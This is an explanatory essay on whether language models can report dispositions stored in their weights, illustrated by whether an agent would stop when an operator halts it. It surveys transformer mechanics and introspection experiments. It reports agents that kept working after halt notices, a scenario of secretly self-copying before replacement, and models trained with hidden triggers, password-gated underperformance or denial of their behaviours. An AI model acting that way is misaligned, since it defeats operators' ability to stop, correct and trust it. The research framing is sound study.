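# Whether dispositions stored in neural network weights are accessible to introspection

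## Weights, activations and dispositions in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how the network transforms any input, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. While processing a particular input, the network also computes temporary numbers called activations. The weights determine how the model tends to behave across situations, but the model produces its text at any given moment from the activations it has just computed. Researchers disagree about whether and how a model can report the tendencies stored in its weights.

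Suppose a company is about to deploy a language model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Someone asks the model, "Would you stop if an operator told you to halt midway through a task?" The model has never been in that situation, and it answers yes. The answer may be true, but it is not obvious what would make it true other than luck.

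Developers have good reason to want a true answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles, meaning that human operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should have no means of tampering with the controls. It also warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or circumvent shutdown. Developers cannot assume that all models respond to a stop instruction in the same way. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent halt notices to agents partway through a routine server check; one model usually stopped, while two others finished the job anyway.

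A developer can test a model's disposition by staging the relevant situation and watching what the model does, but this is slow and can't cover every situation. In one procedure from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an auxiliary model writes 25 scenario scripts for each condition of interest, the model under test plays each one twice, and another auxiliary model grades whether it took the action in question, so a single estimate requires fifty conversations. The same paper also uses a direct question, which describes two situations, tells the model to think about how it would actually behave, and takes a one-letter reply. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry that further training can leave a model with behaviors that are unexpected, harmful or hard to detect. It uses open questions like "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for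 certain types of prompts?" A reliable answer could reveal a behavior that no tester had thought to look for.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that asking a model about its behavior assumes that it is both able and inclined to report accurately on what it would do in situations that have not occurred. A model might have the information and still give a false answer because training taught it to deny the behavior. Access to dispositions concerns the model's ability to report accurately, whether or not it tends to do so.

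### What happens in a forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the architecture in a way that much later work has adopted. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The layers of the network then work in turn on these vectors, one for each position in the text. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

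Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so the vector at each position is the sum of the original token's embedding and everything the layers have contributed so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it, which makes the stream a kind of working memory during the computation.

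Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at a given token, it takes in the vectors at that position and at earlier ones, never later ones, and copies over a mixture in which some positions count for more than others. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works only on the vector at its own position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out both as updates to the stream, and, leaving aside some rescaling of the numbers, both have the form

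h(next) = h + f(h; W)

h stands for the component's input activations, f for its operation, and W for its weights. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

In the example, attention at the end of the question can draw on the vectors above "operator", "halt" and "midway". The layers combine these to give "Yes" a high probability, and a sampling procedure picks it. The program then appends "Yes" to the text, and the network runs again to produce the next token. If the model writes reasoning before it answers, this process repeats many times, and the model's earlier words become part of the input.

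The weights W act on the activations h but are never entries in h. No step in the computation copies a weight matrix into the residual stream, and the text of the question does not contain one. A weight can affect the answer only through the activations it multiplies, so it contributes nothing when they are zero. Some people conclude that a model cannot inspect its own dispositions at all, but that conclusion needs further argument.

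### Dispositions and their basis

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if a certain situation arises, whether or not it ever does. The standard example, which also opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that would shatter if someone struck it. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. A disposition can be written as "if S, then B". For the agent, S is that an operator's halt message arrives when half the work is done, and B is that the agent issues no further commands. Because a language model produces probabilities, B follows S with a certain probability, and a disposition can be strong or weak.

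The glass would break if struck because of its molecular structure. David Lewis proposed that an object with a disposition has some intrinsic property that, together with the triggering condition, would cause the behavior. This property is called the basis of the disposition. Philosophers dispute the details of such accounts, but the weights are the natural candidate for the basis of a language model's dispositions.

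*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a disposition from its basis in the weights, using notation from reinforcement learning. The model's policy, π(a|s), is the function that gives the probability of each next token a after any text s, and θ stands for the parameters, or weights, that govern it. A disposition is a fact about π. The paper uses "policy introspection" for cases where a model correctly computes something about its own policy, and "mechanistic introspection" for cases where the computation also involves the parameters, as when a model predicts its own internal activations or circuits.

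Someone who asks the agent about halting wants one value of the policy, the probability of B given S, not a recital of its weight matrices. The matrices would not help much anyway. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that present understanding of model internals is too poor for a rigorous safety evaluation, so an engineer with a complete printout of the weights still could not tell from it whether the model stops. Two models with quite different weights might also both stop.

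The difficulty is that the model answers by evaluating its policy on the text of the question, whereas the behavior would come from evaluating the same policy on a long record of half-finished work ending in a halt message. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate how different two such inputs can be. In their sample questionnaire item, a model reads a few clear paragraphs saying that it has found an email announcing its replacement and could secretly copy itself. They imagine that a real agent in that position would instead receive a jumble of chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a file listing and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's upgrade among other things, with nothing to indicate that it has a decision to make.

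Weights can store other things besides dispositions of this kind, such as a simple fact that a cue brings out. Elhage and colleagues show that even a transformer with no layers, which only converts each token into a vector and then into scores for the next token, can store the information that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Larger models store far more elaborate facts, some of which can be about the model itself. Training can store the sentence "I stop when an operator tells me to" much as it stores a president's surname.

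Other tendencies are unconditional. One of the models that Shenoy and colleagues built brings up tidal pools in any context, including conversations about its own habits, so it could in principle detect this tendency from what it has just written.

Trigger-conditioned behavior appears only when a specific cue is present in the input. Shenoy and colleagues trained one model to introduce errors only when someone asks it to fix spelling, and others to answer mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Stopping on command is also trigger-conditioned. Its trigger is a real halt message during a task, whereas a question about whether the model would stop only mentions such a message. Experiments are needed to determine whether mentioning a trigger sets off any of the same processing as the trigger itself.

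### Reporting a state and reporting a trait

Shenoy and colleagues distinguish two things that researchers call introspection. Trait introspection is "models' ability to self-report behaviors they have learned from training", while state introspection concerns putting current internal states into words. For example, a model describes a trait when it says whether it would stop if an operator told it to halt, and a state when it says whether the idea of being shut down is active in its processing at that moment.

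In the formula, a report on a state is about h, which exists while the network computes the answer, whereas a report on a trait is about what the network would do under given conditions, which has its basis in W. Success at one kind of report therefore does not establish success at the other, although the same word covers both.

The stricter definitions of introspection were written with states in mind. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, requires that a model's description of its internal state be accurate and depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A description does not qualify if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier output, or if it merely translates the state directly into language, as when an impulse to say "love" leads to the word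 "love".

The first two requirements apply fairly easily to traits. The agent's answer of yes is accurate if it does stop in the situation described. The answer depends on the disposition if a version of the model that would keep working would have answered no for that reason. Experimenters can test both requirements, but only with models whose dispositions they already know.

### How researchers give a model a known disposition

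Researchers usually make such a model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Shenoy and colleagues, for instance, instructed a model to act like a deceptive car mechanic who plays down safety problems, collected its answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. The behavior, which had depended on an instruction in the input, then came from the weights. They also varied the share of training examples that showed the behavior, which was only 6 to 15 percent in one group of models.

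Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often train a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter instead. The original matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices whose product is added to W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together have about 131,000 entries, less than one percent as many. Researchers can also attach, remove and combine adapters. Shenoy and colleagues use one adapter to implant a behavior and a second to get the model to report it.

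A steering vector is a fixed vector v that an experimenter adds to the activations at some layer, so that h becomes h + v, without changing the weights W. The aim is to shift behavior in one direction, for example towards more caution. The same v is added whatever the input. The effect of an adapter, by contrast, varies with the activations it multiplies, so Shenoy and colleagues describe the smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, as a shift that differs from token to token.

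### Where an accurate report could come from

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions three kinds of experiment on what models can report about themselves. In some, models described a policy they had learned in training. In others, models predicted their own behavior, or experimenters altered models' activations to see whether the models would detect the change. If the weights are never an input, a correct answer about halting must draw on something that the forward pass does contain, and it could do so in four ways.

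A model's tendency to react a certain way to an interrupted task might affect the activations it computes when asked about it, even if no task has been interrupted. The model might also simulate the situation by processing a description of the interrupted task with the same weights that would produce the behavior, then reporting the result. Training might also have stored a description of how the model behaves, which the model retrieves like any other fact when asked. Finally, developers might train the model to report its dispositions, using examples for which they already know the right answer.

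## The argument that a forward pass can read only its activations

When the agent answers the question about halting, its input contains the question but no half-finished task and no halt message. An argument against introspection of dispositions rests on what is missing:

1. A model computes its report from activations.
2. Weights affect activations only through the inputs they act on.
3. A disposition concerns inputs that are absent when the model makes its report.
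4. Therefore the model cannot inspect the disposition when it makes its report.

It is hard to dispute that a model computes its report from activations. Randomly sampling each token adds chance, but no information about the weights. The claim that weights act only through inputs needs a small correction, because many networks contain biases, weights that a layer adds to its result whatever the input. A bias affects every pass, including the one that answers the question. But it adds the same number whether or not a halt message has arrived, so a bias alone cannot make behavior depend on the message.

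Naphade and colleagues formally distinguish reports on activations from reports on weights. They write a report on current processing as f(activations(θ, s), π(a|s)), where s is the text in front of the model. They write a report on the weights as f(θ, π(a|s)), which takes the parameters θ directly because it concerns how the parameters shape computation regardless of what the model is processing. They describe introspection that involves the parameters as very limited even in large models, but they left testing it to later work.

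*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares language models with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a program capable of "reflection" can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. In Python, for instance, a program can run a function and can also fetch the function's source code as text. The paper asks whether transformers have such descriptions of their own activations. They have none of their weights, because a forward pass never copies the weights into the activations. An agent with access to its own files could perhaps open the one that holds its weights, but it would then receive the numbers as text, as would any other model that opened the file.

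If inspecting a disposition means reading the weights that underlie it, the conclusion follows. But a model could report a disposition correctly without reading any weights, as long as its activations carried some information about the disposition. The premises don't establish whether activations carry such information. A small example shows a case where they carry none.

### Two networks that differ in one weight

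This example is an illustration with invented numbers, and any real network is far more complicated. Let t measure how strongly the input resembles a genuine halt message in the middle of a task. One unit in the network computes

a = max(0, t − 1)

so it stays at zero until t exceeds 1. The network then adds v·a to a score that decides what the agent does next. A positive score favors stopping and a negative score favors carrying on. Network A has v = +5 and network B has v = −5, and all their other weights are the same.

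| Input | t | a | Network A adds | Network B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about halting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A halt message during a task | 2 | 1 | +5 | −5 |

The two networks have identical activations while they process the question, so they give the same report. But when the halt message arrives, network A stops 99.3 percent of the time and network B stops 0.7 percent of the time, assuming that nothing else contributes to the score and that the usual logistic formula turns it into a probability.

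The general version, the two-network argument, considers two networks that compute the same activations on a question but would behave differently in the situation it asks about. Their answers are identical, so they cannot both be right. If the answers are sampled at random, the networks can answer differently, but their average accuracy on a yes-or-no question is still 50 percent. Suppose network A would stop, network B would not, and both answer "yes, I would stop" with probability 0.9. A is then right 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. Changing the probability of "yes" raises one network's accuracy and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the average stays at 50 percent.

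An outside observer with a perfect record of the activations during the question could not tell the two networks apart either, because the two records are identical. The example therefore depends on the activations lacking the information, not on a model having some special inability to examine itself. An engineer who looked at v could tell the networks apart at once, at least in a network this small.

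Training on the question would not change v either. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and v has no effect while a is zero. If a developer fine-tuned network B until it always answered "yes", v would still be −5. The fine-tuning might alter other weights, including those that compute t, but nothing in the procedure would push B towards stopping.

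The same reasoning applies to other facts about a network. *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection* uses the term "architectural introspection" for a model's ability to report on its own architecture without training on the subject or other access to the information, such as by answering "How many layers do you have?" If a 96-layer network is given an extra layer that always adds zero to the residual stream, the new network has 97 layers but gives exactly the same answers, so at most one of the two can report its number of layers correctly.

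In the halting example, the unit outputs exactly zero below the threshold, but many real models use a smooth curve. With one common curve, GELU, an input of −1 gives about −0.16, so networks A and B would already differ a little on the question. An input of −5 gives about −0.0000014, which usually vanishes when the computer rounds its numbers. A question alone could also activate the unit weakly. If the words "halt" and "operator" raised t to 1.2, a would be 0.2, network A would add +1 and network B would add −1. Their activations would then differ, and later layers could in principle use the difference.

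### How much a longer context determines

A real prompt contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the weights process each one, so it might seem that the activations would reveal the weights given enough text.

Suppose, to simplify, that a layer only multiplies each token's vector x by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W. Each token's output, y = Wx, gives 4,096 equations about the entries of W. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore gives at most about 4.1 million equations, while W has about 16.8 million entries. This leaves at least about 12.7 million of the matrix's degrees of freedom, or 76 percent, undetermined. The number is higher if some tokens' vectors are weighted sums of other tokens' vectors, because those tokens add no new equations.

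Many matrices D give zero for all 1,000 token vectors, so replacing W with W + D would leave every activation unchanged. A rank-16 LoRA adapter could be such a D. The adapter responds to only 16 directions in activation space, and if all 16 were perpendicular to every token vector in the question, it would not affect the answer. It could still have a large effect on how the model processes a halt message whose token vectors pointed along one of those directions.

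A longer prompt closes this gap. Given 4,096 linearly independent vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, only one matrix W fits all the equations. Many current models accept prompts much longer than that. But to use the equations, the model would have to solve for W and then work out what W does to a halt message, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would teach it either step.

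If t never exceeds 1, the threshold keeps information about the unit in networks A and B out of the activations, however long the prompt is. Since a is zero at every token, each token supplies only the equation v × 0 = 0, which holds for any v. The vectors that reach the output weights all have a zero in the same position, so they cannot span the whole space, no matter how many there are.

The two-network argument is compatible with a mathematical result that may appear to contradict it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that transformer language models are injective, which means that different input texts always lead to different internal representations. They also looked for collisions in billions of tests on six models. Because of injectivity, one could in principle recover the prompt from the activations. But the theorem is about different inputs to a network with fixed weights,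 while the two-network argument is about networks with different weights that receive the same input. That argument is consistent with both networks preserving every word of the question.

### Objections to the argument

The facts a model recalls are also stored in its weights. A model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without receiving its weights as an input. Perhaps it could report how it would respond to a halt message in the same way.

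The two cases differ in whether the question supplies the input that the relevant weights act on. The words "capital" and "France" produce activations that the weights storing the fact act on. The weights that would make the agent stop act on a halt message, and the question does not contain one. The question might bring out a stored sentence such as "I stop when an operator tells me to". But the weights that store the sentence need not be the ones that produce the stopping, and either can change without the other. Network B could store that sentence and still keep working after every halt message it received. Naphade and colleagues compare knowledge of one's own weights to a person's knowledge that "I am bad at names", but this too could be a remembered conclusion that the person reached after forgetting many names.

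Attention is another reason for doubt, because it gives a model access to much more than the vector at the current token. At every layer and position, the network computes vectors called keys and values from the residual stream, and the program stores them in the KV cache for use at later tokens. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) summarizes an argument by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Information moving up n layers and across m positions can take those steps in any order, which gives C(m+n, n) routes. For two layers and three positions there are 10 routes, and for twenty of each there are about 138 billion. Janus concludes that it is wrong to say transformers cannot, even in principle, introspect on their earlier states.

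Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that a model can use this access. They added a steering vector for a concept while a model with 32 billion parameters processed an opening exchange, removed the vector, and then asked the model whether they had injected a concept. When the prompt gave no further explanation, the model assigned "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection. When the prompt included Janus's argument and a summary of earlier research, that probability rose to 39.9 percent, while the probability of a false "yes" rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The steering had ended before they asked the question, so information about the injection must have reached the answer through the cache.

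This is a good reply to the view that each token starts afresh. But the cache holds activations, and it contains a trace of a weight only if that weight affected the activations on some earlier input. If no earlier token raised t above 1, networks A and B have identical caches, and attention cannot distinguish them. The same experiments also give reason to doubt that the model knew what kind of change it was detecting. In one version, the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. With the same explanatory text, accuracy was 84 percent under the false description and 70 percent under the true one, where chance is 50 percent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take the similar performance to suggest that the model could not determine the precise nature of the intervention.

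Written reasoning is a stronger challenge to the argument, because it can supply the missing input. Before it answers, the agent might write, "Suppose I have copied half the files and a message arrives: stop now." Those words become part of its input. If they raise t to 2, the unit comes on, networks A and B compute different things, and their answers can diverge in the right direction. Predicting one's own behavior by simulating the situation depends on this possibility. Extra passes alone do not make the networks diverge. An agent could write ten pages about the importance of human oversight without raising t above 1, and networks A and B would write them with exactly the same probability. The imagined message may also affect t much less than a real one would.

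The last objection is that such pairs may be rare among trained networks. The two-network argument shows only that, for a given answer, there could be a network that gives it falsely. Training adjusts the same weights on many kinds of text, so the weights that handle talk about stopping may overlap with those that handle a real order to stop.

Suppose training produced 100 networks that had identical activations on the question and all answered "yes", and that 95 of them would in fact stop. The answer would be right 95 percent of the time, even though the five networks that would not stop gave the same answer. A developer who knew these numbers could reasonably rely on the answer for most purposes. But its reliability would come from a regularity in how training works. If someone changed v in one of the 95 networks, the answer would stay the same and become false.

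There is evidence that reports can track an individual model's tendencies more closely than this. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models to make choices on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had randomly chosen importance values for five attributes of the options, such as the features of a condo. The fine-tuning data included the choices but not the importance values. When the models were asked in a fresh conversation how heavily each attribute counted, their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the importance values they actually used. Models without this fine-tuning could not guess the values. Fine-tuning on the choices must therefore have also changed the activations on the questions, which a difference in a silent unit would not do.

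It is unclear how far this applies to halting. For Plunkett and colleagues' models, a choice between two condos and a question about condos could be worded similarly, whereas a halt message in a long record of commands may look very different from a question about halting. Developers also sometimes create silent differences on purpose. For example, Shenoy and colleagues trained models whose behavior is triggered by a password, which an ordinary question would not include. Only experiments can settle whether fine-tuning nevertheless leaves a trace in the activations before the trigger appears.

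### Accuracy without a guarantee

The premises imply only that a model's report about a disposition, made without the trigger, may be accurate but is not guaranteed to be, because a network with the same activations could have the opposite disposition. The original conclusion, that a model cannot inspect its dispositions, is too strong if it means that the model's reports must be wrong or no better than guesses.

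A developer should therefore ask whether the agent's "yes" depends on the disposition. The fact that the model cannot see its weights doesn't help answer this, since it is true of every answer the model gives, including the correct ones. An experimenter can test for dependence by training two versions of a model that respond differently to a halt message, then comparing their activations and answers on the question.

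Having the relevant input does not guarantee an accurate report either. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to direct questions about language with the probabilities that the same models assigned to strings of text, which researchers can read directly without running a long agentic task. The study found no evidence that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than a near-identical model would. A network can use a capacity that is not available to the part of the computation that answers questions about it.

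### Whether introspection has to happen within a single pass

Researchers disagree about whether a model's report counts as introspection if the model writes something first. Many experiments exclude written reasoning. Naphade and colleagues, for example, ask a model to predict a particular word of the answer it would give to a question. They tell it to output only that word, without thinking step by step, to stop it from writing out the answer and copying the word. They accept that written reasoning might improve performance, but leave that to future research. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not let the model write anything before they measure its answer. They supply the words "The answer is" and measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token.

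The case for this restriction is that anyone can read what the agent has written. Once it has written "I would finish copying the files first", another model could read that sentence and predict that the agent would not stop at once. An accurate report at that point need not show that the agent knows anything about itself that a reader doesn't. A single pass produces no such intermediate text, so the report can draw only on the prompt, the weights or the activations.

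The case against is that a difficulty for experimenters should not become part of the definition of introspection. A single pass allows only a fixed number of computing steps, and people have no comparable limit when they reflect on themselves. Someone who takes a minute to work out how they would react to bad news, perhaps talking to themselves as they do so, may still be introspecting. A model that reasons in writing might also still draw on something private, since attention gives later passes access to earlier activations that no reader of the text can see.

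Some critics go further and hold that one pass is too little for any introspection, because introspection is recursive, as when a person notices a thought and then notices the noticing. Others have suggested that a network that passes information only forward cannot monitor its own processing at all. But a late layer can operate on what an earlier layer has added to the residual stream, and a still later layer can operate on the result. This allows a few levels of monitoring within one pass, although ordinary training may not produce any.

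The boundary between one pass and many is also less clear than the debate suggests. *notes on transformer consciousness*, a post that its writer labels very speculative, makes the non-speculative point that feeding text a model generated token by token back in as a prompt produces the same activations as before. The model can process that prompt in one pass, so a single pass can repeat a computation that originally took hundreds. The post also notes that attention at any given layer can use only what earlier positions had computed by that layer. A result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only if the model turns it into a token and then reads it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, far less than a vector of several thousand numbers can.

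It may therefore be more useful to ask whether a report depended on tokens that the model chose along the way than to count passes. That dependence matters a great deal for research on privileged access, meaning a model's advantage in knowing about itself over an outside observer with comparable information. It matters less to a developer who wants to know whether the agent will halt. If an hour of written reasoning makes the answer more reliable, the developer should allow the hour, and can read the reasoning as well. Even if the agent must produce its report in a single pass, the report is about a tendency that takes many passes to show itself, as the agent reads the message, perhaps deliberates, and issues another command or doesn't.

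## What concept-injection experiments show about present states

The two-network argument does not apply to a report about current activations, because those activations exist while the model computes its answer. However, an experimenter still needs to know which report would be correct. Researchers have dealt with this by inserting a concept into the activations and then asking the model about it.

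### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey calls this method concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he gave a Claude model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer, just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations from prompts that replaced "bread" with other words. The resulting vector, v, represents whatever is specific to bread.

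In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed the question and wrote its reply, Lindsey added a multiple of the steering vector v at the chosen layer. The size of that multiple is the injection strength.

Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply passed if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the concept word. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

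Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20 percent of the time when the concept was injected at a suitable strength and at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3 percent, but a "yes" from these models is still good evidence of an injection. A "no" is much weaker evidence that there was no injection. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects 20 percent of them with no false alarms, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to 44 percent.

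Lindsey found that injections did not make a model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, which is evidence against a general bias toward yes. He also considered whether the model said yes because doing so let it talk about the injected concept. The detection rate was still 18 percent when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

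The failures show that an activation can influence a reply without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

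In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's replies, where it did not belong, and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The answer therefore depended on earlier activations, but this also let an experimenter make the model claim a word it had not chosen.

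### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 3.6 to 53.9 percent of usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 percent for reporting an injection and 12.9 percent for naming the concept. Neither model falsely reported an injection, but the experimenters ran only 30 control trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

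Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times. If the detection mechanism had access to the concept, one would expect wrong guesses to resemble the right answer, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. On their account, correct guesses come from the injection, which makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. When they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but for injections at later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often.

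They also found a stronger bias toward answering yes than Lindsey had. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where this did not happen, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often than that when asked about injected thoughts, so some of the effect remains after controlling for the bias, but a raw detection rate can greatly overstate it.

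Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that information about the concept persists. After removing the steering vector, they gave their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They read the answer from a layer near the end of the network using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into token scores as if it were the final one. With the best prompt, this method gave the right number 99.9 percent of the time for "programming" and 89 percent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that a lasting effect of the injection need not be available to whatever mechanism detects the injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

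The logit lens also showed that the Qwen model's final answer can fail to reflect a detection. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The effect of prompting is also hard to predict. The explanatory text that raised this model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

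### The mechanism behind the reports

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, detects injections. They used an approximation of its MLPs that splits their activity into features, each responding to a particular kind of content. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" and are active by default. An injection at layer 37 activates many "evidence carriers" in the next few layers, and these suppress the gates. Resetting the most important gates to their no-injection values reduced the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

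Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on a common set of gates. This fits the finding that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept. In Gemma, naming the concept relies largely on separate mechanisms in later layers.

The circuit appears to develop after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The pretrained Gemma model produced reports of an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. In another model family, the ability to distinguish the two kinds of trial first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Training also seems to suppress some detections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

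A question with more than two possible answers avoids yes-bias. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector at one of ten token positions, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own text as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among the positions. These figures are for 100 test concepts taken from the 300 that had worked best in preliminary trials.

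Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, that jointly affect whether a model reports any position. One or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When they made those later heads attend to a different position, the model most often named that one instead. Macar and colleagues had found that no single head mattered much in Gemma3-27B and that the MLPs accounted for most of the effect. The two results may be compatible, because the tasks and models differ and because a group of heads can matter even if each one is dispensable.

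However, locating an injection may not require much introspection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, 2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences while OLMo 3 32B, a model with public training checkpoints, processed them. They also trained a linear probe, a simple external classifier, to find the altered sentence from the activations. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. By the end of its training, the base model reached 89.6 percent.

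Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time, which is better than chance. A strong injection, here four times the size of a typical activation, leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens whether or not the network has learned anything. The model has to learn how to turn this trace into an answer. That is a real ability, but it is little evidence about whether the model could report something that leaves a fainter trace or none.

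### A control that changes only the prompt

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms on normal trials. But they also labeled gaslight trials as injections. The experimenters then added manipulation through the prompt as a third possible answer, alongside injection and nothing. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

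This result undermines the claim that the reports track interventions on activations specifically. A "yes" from these models may mean only that something is unusual, so a developer could not use it to tell tampering from an odd prompt. The reports may still depend on the activations, because the instruction about an obsession changes those too, and a detector of unusual activations would respond to both the instruction and an injection. In Lindsey's comparison, the text is the same with and without an injection, so the difference in the answers must come from inside the network. Singh and colleagues accept this and do not conclude that the models lack introspective capacities. They could not test the Claude models, whose activations are not accessible to outsiders.

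Researchers still disagree about whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues argue that it does if the report depends on the internal change and is more than a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own state as a state, which is a requirement about what introspection is rather than how often a model answers correctly.

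In experiments without injections, the model may also be able to infer the answer from the input. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict such labels about as well from the input embeddings alone. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the most common label.

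### Training models to report internal quantities

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their ordinary processing. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. Some questions are about mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Other questions are about entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

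The right answer depends on the weights, which change during training. Geiping therefore took each answer from the same forward pass that he used to train the model, so that it never learned to report an outdated state. To discourage guessing from the text, he also gave less weight to examples that a lookup table could answer from the token and the type of question. These are the results for the main model, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 experts per layer:

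| Quantity reported | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Expert at a given lower rank | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

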